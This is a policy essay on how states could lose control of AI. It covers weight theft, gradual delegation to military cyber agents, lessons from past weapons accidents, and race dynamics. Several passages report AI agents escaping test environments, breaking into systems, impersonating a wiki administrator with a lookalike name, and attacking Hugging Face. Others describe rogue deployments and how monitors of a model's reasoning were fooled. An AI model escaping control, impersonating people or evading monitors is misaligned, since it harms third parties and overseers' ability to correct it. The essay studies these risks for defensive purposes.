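Rivalry makes an AI's weights more valuable to steal, and it makes their owner less willing to accept security that slows its researchers. Theft shrinks the owner's lead, which makes the race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Stafford and colleagues found cases in which a laggard that catches up becomes safer, but only because it has come to understand the technology better, whereas a thief catches up without that understanding.

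The size of a model's file helps defenders somewhat. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it in less than three hours. If the owner limits all traffic leaving the secure network to 100 kilobytes a second, the same copy takes almost four months, which gives guards far more time to notice. The limit would inconvenience researchers, and it would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so the owner also has to restrict physical access to the machines.

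### Gradual delegation

An agency can also lose control of an AI agent through a long series of reasonable decisions. It gives the agent a small job, checks the work, finds it good and stops checking, then gives it a bigger job. The people who used to do the work move to other posts, and other offices start to rely on what the agent produces. Some years later the agency finds that it can't switch the agent off without losing something it needs every day. The military logistics scenario in *Signals in the Noise* ends similarly.

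Army Cyber Command has openly described the early steps. According to Ceder, staff watch agents do routine tasks, and a board decides which of these agents may do unsupervised. Eubank says the command considers how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". In *Forging the Future*, an earlier U.S. Army account of its plans, the command expected to reach semi-autonomous agents by 2033. By October 2026 it had planned a cyber protection team made up entirely of agents, so it may reach that stage years early.

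This is a sensible way to introduce agents, and it resembles the staged trials that make testing more reliable. But the board, as Ceder describes it, considers one task at a time. Even if each approval is right, none requires anyone to ask how disruptive it would be to take all the tasks back from the agents.

Eubank's own figures suggest how quickly the burden of switching off agents could grow. In one case, an agent did in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months, or about 125 working days. At that rate, one agent does the work of about 60 officers, and a command that switched off ten would need about 600 trained people to replace them. Eubank presumably chose a striking example, but even if the usual gain is a tenth as large, the command would need about 60 people with skills that its staff may no longer practise.

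Competition makes these steps hard to reverse. If adversaries' use of agents is a reason to adopt them, it is equally a reason to keep them, and an officer who proposes taking a job back from an agent will seem to be proposing that the country fall behind. The board could guard against this by deciding in advance how long the command must be able to work without its agents, and refusing to give them any new task that would make that impossible. It would have to test this by switching the agents off for a day or a week, much as armed forces already train to work without satellite navigation.

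### How the routes compare

Only the first row of this table rests on a well-documented case. The rest is judgement.

| Route | How quickly control is lost | Who would probably notice first | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape in development | Days, after weeks of small signs | The victim | Usually, while the AI still runs on the owner's computers |
| Cyber agent beyond its target | Hours or days | The victim, possibly a bystander | Hardly, once copies have spread |
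| Rival systems reacting to each other | Seconds or minutes | Both sides, too late to prevent it | The exchange can end, but some damage may remain |
| Stolen or leaked weights | Hours to months for the copying | Perhaps nobody | No |
| Gradual delegation | Years | Whoever tries to switch the system off | Yes, at a rising cost |

Theft of an AI may be more dangerous than a runaway exchange between cyber agents, because the owner may never learn of the theft and can't reverse it. A runaway exchange would happen faster, but it would be obvious within minutes, and both governments would want it to end.

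When an agent escapes or goes beyond its target, the victim will often know before the owner does. If the owner is a state, the victim may be its main rival, which will have to decide how to respond before anyone has told it that the attack was an accident.

The routes can also combine. If an agency relies on AI agents to defend its network, it can't easily shut them all down to stop one that has escaped. Gradual delegation could therefore take away the remedy that worked for OpenAI in July.

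## What do past accidents in state weapons programmes show?

No government has publicly admitted that an AI escaped from one of its weapons programmes. The closest evidence of how states behave before and after such an accident therefore comes from older weapons. Danzig's CNAS report drew on the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks for the same reason. The five accidents below had different causes, from mistaken physics to misplaced trust in a computer.

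### Castle Bravo, 1954

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Bravo. Its planners expected a 6-megaton explosion and got 15 megatons, about 1,000 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the error to the fuel, lithium deuteride, which released far more energy than the scientists had expected, though the full explanation is still classified.

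Bravo caused harm partly because of its size, but also because it went off on a coral islet and threw up huge amounts of radioactive debris. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test in 1961 produced much less fallout because its fireball never touched the ground. Bravo's fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. In *Castle Bravo*, an official American history, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) count about 665 islanders who received excessive doses.

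Secrecy made this worse. The Navy had declared a danger area of 57,000 square miles to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health. The crew of a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the area had no warning of the test, and fallout contaminated all 23 of them. When the boat reached home, American specialists refused for security reasons to tell the Japanese doctors what the fallout contained.

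Nobody could recover Bravo's fallout once it had spread. Evacuation limited the islanders' doses, but it came two days late for two atolls, and some islands stayed uninhabitable for years. The military made the danger area ten times larger and tested five more bombs by mid-May. When India's prime minister proposed a halt to testing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that Moscow could cheat and so "neutralize" the American lead. Protests over Bravo helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty, but not until 1963.

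### Sverdlovsk, 1979

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. People from the Soviet weapons programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a vent filter (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). The laboratory's managers presumably believed their filters made it safe to work with anthrax inside a city.

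Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, documented 66 deaths and traced the source to a military laboratory by mapping where patients had spent their days in the week of April 2. Of the 66 patients they could place, 60 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, downwind from the laboratory. Sheep and cattle died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The wind blew in that direction for most of April 2 and hardly ever again that month. The team thought that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak, though American weapons experts believed the laboratory must have released pounds.

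Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* points out that the military kept the cause even from local health authorities, who might otherwise have saved more people. Doctors didn't confirm anthrax until April 11. Among those who died, illness most often began nine or ten days after exposure, so a warning on the first day would have given doctors about a week to hand out antibiotics. Instead, officials blamed contaminated meat. They eventually treated patients' households and vaccinated most adults in the district, but they also burned meat at checkpoints and had stray dogs shot. The outbreak ended mainly because the leak was brief and anthrax doesn't pass from person to person.

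The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so it couldn't explain the accident without admitting that it had broken the treaty. The KGB seized the hospital records, and Soviet media dismissed American accusations as an attempt to spur the arms race. The denial also persuaded some independent experts. Meselson, a Harvard biologist, told a US Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the meat story, and changed his mind only after visiting the city in the 1990s.

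The main change before 1992 was to move production to Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan, where scientists developed a strain three times as lethal. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth and banned the weapons programme.

### Stuxnet and EternalBlue

Stuxnet was a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. The United States and Israel probably built it, although neither has admitted this. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the worm travelled on USB sticks and local networks until a copy got inside.

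Stuxnet's builders evidently expected it to stay hidden and fairly close to its target. They programmed it to delete itself from a USB stick after infecting three computers, and to stop spreading in June 2012. But it had to spread on its own to reach a plant cut off from outside networks, and that ability also let it spread elsewhere. It had already left Iran when security researchers discovered it in June 2010, and within months they had counted about 100,000 infected computers.

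Stuxnet did little harm to most of the computers it infected because its destructive code ran only where it detected the equipment used at Natanz. This restriction held even though the limits on the worm's spread failed. That suggests a state should put more effort into restricting what a cyber agent can do than into predicting where it will go. Security companies stopped the worm by publishing how it worked, and Microsoft fixed the vulnerabilities it had used. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the White House had learned of the escape before the public did and had decided to continue the attacks. Neither the American nor the Israeli government has said what it changed afterwards.

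EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers, caused damage only after the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost control of it. The NSA had kept the underlying flaw secret from Microsoft for years, because a repair would have ended the tool's use against foreign targets. American officials used the phrase "nobody but us" for weaknesses they thought only they could exploit. But a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool, and nobody has publicly established how. The NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a repair in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April, before many organisations had installed the repair.

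In May, WannaCry used the tool to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American government later blamed North Korea. A British researcher halted most of the attack the same day by registering a web address he had found in the code, without knowing that the program would shut down if the address existed.

NotPetya, which Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine in June, had no such switch. It also stole passwords, which let it spread to patched computers. It crippled multinational companies, infected some firms in Russia itself and did about $10 billion of damage, by an American government estimate. Victims had to disconnect and rebuild their networks. In November the White House published its rules for deciding which flaws to report to manufacturers, but the rules still let agencies keep some flaws secret.

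### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The Patriot air-defence system has an automatic mode in which it fires unless a person stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), Patriot's designers took the logic for this mode from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear missiles. Patriot works in much busier skies than Safeguard, which operated at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit.

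Crews first used the automatic mode in combat in 1991, against Iraqi missiles, and the Army was very confident in it afterwards. Hawley, an Army psychologist, warned in a 1992 paper that people tend to trust such systems too much, but the Army ignored the warning. It then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews fired at all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably destroyed every one. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in the same month. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, calculated that there were about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate could result in allied deaths.

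On March 22 a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado, killing both men aboard. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several problems that contributed. The computer's criteria covered missiles from all over the world, and narrower criteria based on Iraq's weapons would have been safer. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed without alerting its crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had limited information about the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to trust the system.

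Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that people could check again before anything fired. On April 2 the system reported an enemy missile that didn't exist, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". The officer only wanted to prepare, but a ready launcher in automatic mode fires by itself, so the switch from standby, introduced as a precaution after the first accident, triggered a launch. The interceptor hit a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

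The Air Force then took away the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This was practical only because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles. The Army later added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the computer. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still happened in tests. The Army became complacent after a success, which could happen to any agency whose AI performs well in its first crisis. Secrecy and competition with a close rival explain little of this case.

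### Normal accidents and high reliability

Hawley describes the shootdowns as "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, where small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw. The other is tight coupling, where each step follows so quickly from the last that people have no time to understand the problem and intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity.

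Other researchers replied by studying organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. They concluded that good management can make up for human weaknesses. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists what these organisations have in common: their leaders put safety first, they have independent back-ups, the people closest to a problem can act on it, and everyone trains constantly and learns from near-misses. Hawley says that Patriot units never met this standard, and that some of the organisations that do meet it had to build subcultures that often clash with the rest of their service.

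In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both schools. Perrow's theory predicts frequent accidents with nuclear weapons, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. The high-reliability school studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a pilot in trouble could usually wait or land elsewhere. Leveson and colleagues argue that coupling depends largely on design. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct a mistake. Requiring a person's approval before cyber agents act outside their own network would loosen coupling in the same way. But loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, which makes them harder for states to accept in a race.

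The five accidents support Perrow's theory less than one might expect. Only the Patriot shootdowns clearly came from a combination of small faults, and Hawley had seen the danger 11 years earlier. A routine check could have caught the missing filter at Sverdlovsk. Bravo's designers misunderstood how its fuel would behave. The NSA lost a hacking tool that it could have made harmless years earlier by reporting the software flaw it exploited. Better management could have prevented some of these accidents and limited the damage from others, but it is less clear whether competing states ever manage their weapons that well.

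### What Sagan found

In his 1993 book *The limits of safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal. If high reliability is possible anywhere, it should be possible there, because everyone involved has overwhelming reasons to prevent an accident and works under military discipline.

Some of the record supports the high-reliability school. There was no accidental war, and B-52 bombers flew about 20 million miles on alert around the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 without a reported accident. But Sagan also uncovered near-accidents that outsiders had not known about. On October 25, 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. This set off an alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin that wrongly signalled the start of a war. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the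 runway to stop them. Three days later, operators at a radar station detected a satellite near Cuba just as someone loaded a training tape of a Soviet attack, and they reported that a real attack had begun.

Safety measures themselves created danger. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. The Air Force had sent it there to monitor a missile-warning radar, so that if contact with the radar was lost, commanders could tell whether it had malfunctioned or been attacked. If the bomber had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they would in a Soviet attack.

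In *Limits of safety*, a short summary of the research, Sagan gives three reasons why nuclear organisations can't be as safe as they hope. Back-ups often share a hidden weakness, one failure quickly causes others, and people protect their own interests instead of learning from accidents. Sagan therefore mostly agrees with Perrow.

Leveson and colleagues reply that the same near-misses could show either how lucky the world was or how well its defences worked. Which reading is right depends on what stopped each one. If a planned safeguard did, that is evidence that the defences worked, but a car on a runway looks more like improvisation and luck. Sagan's point about learning fits the later cases. The United States did not end its programme after Bravo, nor did the Soviet Union after Sverdlovsk, and the Army did not act on Hawley's warning until three people had died.

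### How far the comparison with AI holds

Secrecy is the strongest parallel between these accidents and the accidental release of an AI. At Bikini and Sverdlovsk, the states responsible withheld information that doctors needed, and both had something to hide besides the accident. If an AI agent escaped from a classified programme, its victims would need to know what it could do and which weaknesses it was exploiting. The state that owned it would be reluctant to tell them, because doing so would reveal its best cyber weapons.

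Tight coupling is also a problem with AI. Patriot crews had a minute to react, and the cyber agents that armies now want would give people less time. The evidence that haste causes accidents is weaker. A Patriot battery went to war without its communications equipment, and the Joint Chiefs refused to pause testing for fear of losing their lead. But in none of the five cases is it clear that engineers skipped a check because of a rival and then had an accident that the check would have prevented. The argument that rivalry could cause an AI accident in this way still rests mostly on the race models and on what governments say they intend.

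Past accidents reveal little about how an escaped AI that can plan would behave. Fallout drifts and decays, and spores travel on the wind. A computer worm can copy itself, but it only follows the instructions written into it, so researchers could work out what Stuxnet would do next by analysing its code. WannaCry kept checking for the web address that switched it off. A capable AI agent might notice such a switch and remove it, or look for a new way in when defenders closed the old one. Defenders also could not predict its next move by inspecting its weights. CNAS says that as recently as 2025, AI models lacked the hacking skill to copy themselves to outside computers, so this was not a pressing concern.

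In other ways AI is easier to manage than these weapons were. Bravo's designers couldn't measure their bomb's power without setting it off, whereas engineers can test an AI thousands of times in a closed environment, though the results are imperfect. A state can also switch off its own data centre, while it has no such control over anthrax once it is in the air.

### The programmes nobody remembers

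People remember accidents more readily than programmes in which nothing went wrong. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, and Kunkle and Ristvet say that Bravo was the only American test anywhere that caused prompt harm to civilians. Someone who knew only about Bravo would badly overestimate how often tests caused such harm.

A lack of accidents can also be misleading. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years without an accidental nuclear explosion. If the chance of one had been 3.7% every year, there would have been about a 5% chance of getting through 80 years without any (0.963^80). So the record rules out a high annual risk, but we can't conclude from it that the risk is low enough for a weapon that could destroy a city.

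Secrecy makes accidents in state programmes look rarer than they were, whereas memory makes them look more common, because people tend to forget the programmes that ran without one. The Soviet Union hid the cause of the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak for 13 years, and the near-accidents with US nuclear weapons that Scott Sagan documented stayed out of public view for decades. A fair estimate of how often state programmes fail would have to include both the programmes without accidents and the hidden accidents, but governments still keep many of those records classified.

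## How likely is such a release?

Nobody has measured how often states accidentally release an AI they can't control. Danzig thought in 2018 that nobody could reliably estimate this kind of risk, and that is still true. The available figures are experts' guesses, companies' ratings of their own models and modellers' assumptions, and most of them are about other events. They support only a rough judgement that small, containable releases are likely if governments keep deploying agents at the present pace. Nobody has good grounds for estimating the probability of a permanent loss of control.

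Even the known incidents at AI companies don't establish a single rate. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins, or one in 47,000 transcripts. The company later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds, which brought the total to four, or one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500 because the second search included a vast number of sessions in which little could have gone wrong. For a classified programme, outsiders know neither the number of incidents nor the number of sessions.

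### What the surveys and models refer to

The largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe from AI, and that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. These figures cover catastrophes from AI built by anyone, but they leave out less serious accidental releases, such as an army losing control of a cyber agent for a week and then recovering it.

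The survey is also out of date. Its respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and Rendall and colleagues note that many experts now expect this within a decade. Respondents to a newer survey would still have little evidence to draw on. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes probabilities of AI catastrophe as mostly experts' best guesses. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction through AI is too unlike anything in the past for anyone to extrapolate from a record, and that no theory exists from which to calculate the odds. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that nobody can even list all the outcomes that would need a probability.

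Lohn, in a brief published by CSET, suggests giving two numbers instead of one. Suppose a die has stars on one side, no stars on two others, and three hidden sides. The evidence supports a "belief" of 1/6 that it will land on stars, but the "plausibility" is 4/6, because only two sides are ruled out. The gap between the numbers shows how much is unknown. For a permanent loss of control, the gap would be very wide, which a single figure such as 5% hides.

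Roussel and colleagues use a 15% risk of catastrophe in their own model of rivalry between states. They chose that figure after looking at the surveys, so it is an assumption and the model can't confirm it. It also changes the question, because the researchers in the surveys were not estimating the risk of a race between two governments. (Two of the seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.)

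A calculation much cruder than their model shows how much the advice depends on the risk fed into it. Suppose a state is sure to win if it races and gets nothing if it doesn't. With a 15% risk of catastrophe, racing is worthwhile unless a catastrophe would be more than 5.7 times as bad as a safe win would be good (0.85 ÷ 0.15). With an assumed risk of 75%, that threshold falls to a third (0.25 ÷ 0.75). Changing the risk figure can therefore reverse the advice to the government without any new evidence about AI.

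### Why METR called the present risk low

Company risk ratings are more directly relevant because they cover particular models in use. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment one step higher, as "low".

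METR examined the August rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk from Anthropic's models in July was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but redacted nothing.

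Anthropic's own argument has a similar weak point. The company considers it "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned throughout without anyone knowing. But if one were, the company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. The agents could finish some software projects that take experts weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the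 skills an escaped agent would need to stay free. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Limited capability is an unreliable safeguard because developers are working to make models more capable. METR reported in November that the length of the software tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths were less certain, and one kind of error could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at METR's pace models would make up that difference in a little over four months. Task length is a poor measure of stealth, so these figures don't show when an agent could evade a search. They suggest, however, that a rating from July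 may not hold for long.

Such a model has the same limits when a government uses it, but the company's monitoring may be missing. During a test inside Anthropic, a METR researcher who stood in for a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. An agency that installed the model without that monitoring would rely even more on the model's lack of skill.

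### Small risks over many deployments

A low risk from each deployment can add up to a substantial risk over many. Suppose, for illustration, that each deployment of an AI agent has a 1% chance of ending in an accidental release. If the deployments are independent, the chance of at least one release in 20 deployments is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

| Assumption | Deployments | Chance of at least one release |
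|---|---|---|
| 1% each, independent | 20 | 18% |
| 1% chance of a flaw that makes every copy fail | 20 | 1% |
| Starts at 1%, falls by a tenth each time | 20 | 8% |
| Starts at 1%, rises by a tenth each time | 20 | 44% |
| Three states, 1% each | 60 | 45% |
| Three states, 2% each | 60 | 70% |

Failures in real deployments aren't independent. If all 20 agents use the same model and a hidden flaw makes either every copy fail or none, the chance of any release stays at 1%. If the flaw does cause a release, all 20 agents escape together, including any that the agency meant to use against the others. The average number of releases is 0.2 whether or not failures are independent, so a shared flaw makes accidents rarer but worse. Anthropic's four break-ins had a partly shared cause, since one outside partner had built all the tests involved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

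Learning from near misses can more than halve the overall chance of a release, as the third row shows, but only if people notice the near misses and fix their causes. But each new agent is also likely to be more capable than the last and to have wider access. If that raises the risk by a tenth with each deployment, the twentieth has a 6% chance of a release, and the overall chance is 44%.

When more states compete, there are more deployments, and each is probably riskier, because the race models predict that extra entrants reduce everyone's safety. Secrecy also keeps states from learning from each other's near misses. But states that build on the same published or stolen model share its flaws. This makes the chance that at least one of them has a release lower than the table's figures, though it makes simultaneous failures more likely.

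Stix and colleagues make a related argument without numbers. They expect society eventually to give AI enough access and authority that one fault could cause a loss of control, and think it highly likely that such a threat would follow at some point. Even if researchers solved alignment, ordinary malfunctions would remain. This is plausible, but it depends heavily on "eventually", which could mean many decades. If the risk were 1% a year, the cumulative risk would take 69 years to reach 50%, and people could do a lot about the problem in that time.

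### Which doubts survive 2026

*Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, sorts opinion about AI into three camps. The first regards the current excitement as a "mirage". The second thinks AI is a powerful but "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, and the third expects "autonomous power", in which AI systems may escape human control. The mirage view has fared worst, because AI agents do weeks of expert work and break into real companies, though it may be right about some of the products that governments buy.

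The normal-technology view is much stronger. Useful inventions have usually spread slowly, because organisations have to buy them, adapt to them and discover where they fail. Each step gives people time to correct mistakes. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production. Armed forces have further reasons for caution. If adoption takes decades, a government may learn to control its agents long before it depends on them.

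But software can be adopted very quickly. About half the Pentagon's staff may have been using its AI platform daily within six months of its launch. An AI can also escape during development, before anyone has adopted it. The problems FAS associates with normal technology, such as brittle systems and people who trust them too much, can also cause an accidental release. Slow adoption therefore remains a good reason to doubt that AI will soon control weapons everywhere, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that a cyber agency will accidentally release an AI.

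Others doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, and faster coding doesn't supply more chips or shorten every experiment. Rendall and colleagues describe the philosopher David Thorstad's work as perhaps among the strongest in support of this view. The researchers surveyed in 2023 were divided, but more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

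Evidence from 2026 weakens this objection but does not refute it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's complaint that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests in this area no longer distinguish between strong models.

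It is still unclear how much faster research has become. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret that evidence. It remains reasonable to doubt that superintelligence will arrive suddenly, but the cyber agent in the opening case needs no further improvement to escape.

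The most hopeful objection is that small accidents will come first and teach everyone to be careful. Small accidents did come first. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major incidents in which agents got out of their test environments. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded by slowing some of their training to improve safety.

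Their record before that is less reassuring. In May, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. One posed as the wiki's administrator by replacing a letter in the administrator's name with a Cyrillic lookalike. Moody says OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before disclosing it. By then its agents had also attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly attributes the summer's incidents to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in system cards before the incidents happened.

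Cotra calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Without such methods, people can disagree about whether an incident was a warning. For example, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, though Mowshowitz says it later walked the letter back. There is a fair chance that a state will have a small accident before a large one, but it is much less likely that the people who see the small one, in a secret programme under pressure from a rival, will be free to stop work and explain it to others.

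## Would a lead for one country, or threats against its rival, lower the risk?

A government can change how dangerous its competition with a rival is without the rival's consent. It can try to get so far ahead that it has time to be careful, or threaten to wreck the rival's most dangerous AI projects. It can also worry less about who comes first and prepare to withstand whatever either country builds.

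### The argument that the safer state should win

If one country is more careful than the other, the world seems better off if the careful one builds the most powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case for the United States in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a "healthy lead" would give the United States and its allies a margin of error around the arrival of superintelligence. They could use part of the lead to spend extra time on alignment while their rivals caught up. Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Export controls on advanced chips would help by slowing China down.

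The race models partly support the idea that a lead would lower the risk, since a leader that is far enough ahead can take full precautions without being overtaken. But the leader also has to know that it is ahead, stay ahead and then choose to slow down.

The lead in models is short. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with published weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The cyber agency in the opening case wanted six more months of tests, which would use up nearly all of the cybersecurity lead.

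Both estimates cover only models that outsiders can use, and neither government can be sure what the other country's laboratories are holding back. *Infinite Potential* describes a RAND exercise about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Participants wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether a breakthrough gave its owner a lasting advantage. Their guesses about whether an advantage would last affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but make a crisis more dangerous.

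The gap in computing power looks much wider. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but Huawei also makes far fewer chips than its American competitor Nvidia.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by the computing power they have for adapting and running models (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND, 2025). If he is right, export controls do more to limit how many agents China can run than to keep it from having a capable one. Running fewer agents would reduce the chances of an accident, but even a single agent could be accidentally released.

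Theft could end the lead in models within hours. Brundage cites RAND experts who found that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most skilled state hackers. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, adds that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it needs and try to use the technology better. In that case, the United States would be cutting its precautions to beat a country that did not plan to reach AGI first.

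The leading country would also probably not use its lead to improve safety. Companies do most of the work, and an American company's closest competitor is often another American company. If one of them paused for three months to run tests, the United States might still be ahead of China, but the company might fall behind a domestic competitor. According to Brundage, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their 2025 policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did. Companies gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage attributes part of the change to better-established safety procedures and part to competition.

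US government policy, including Hegseth's January memo, doesn't suggest a plan to slow down either. Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to pursue "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. The known incidents also don't show which of the two countries is more careful.

A lead measured in months may also be worth less for safety than it seems. If AI sped up AI research tenfold, a three-month lead would represent two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The leader would have far more powerful systems than its rival but still only three months to check them. AI could speed up the checking too, but the leader would then be relying on systems it did not yet know it could trust.

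### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to superintelligence exposes the United States to three risks. First, it could lose the race, since at most one country can win and nothing guarantees which one.

Second, the race could start a war. It would encourage states to automate military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones. AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, so both sides could enter a crisis believing they would win. A state that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack to prevent it. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the two countries.

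Third, people could lose control of the AI. A race leaves less time for alignment research and draws money and researchers away from it. Racing also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together on safety. Rendall and colleagues consider this the most serious of the three, because humanity might never recover.

A strategy that reduces one of these risks can increase another. Aschenbrenner's plan, for example, would lower the risk of losing to China, but a widening American lead might tempt China to attack. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes both that China would let the United States reach superintelligence and that the United States could then intimidate China or overthrow its government without unacceptable consequences. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

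The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with AGI couldn't be confident of disarming a nuclear power. It would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs almost simultaneously, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could also add decoys and cut its weapons off from outside networks. China could therefore refuse an American safety regime even if American AI were far better. But if Fearon is right, losing the race is also less frightening, which should leave both countries more room for precautions.

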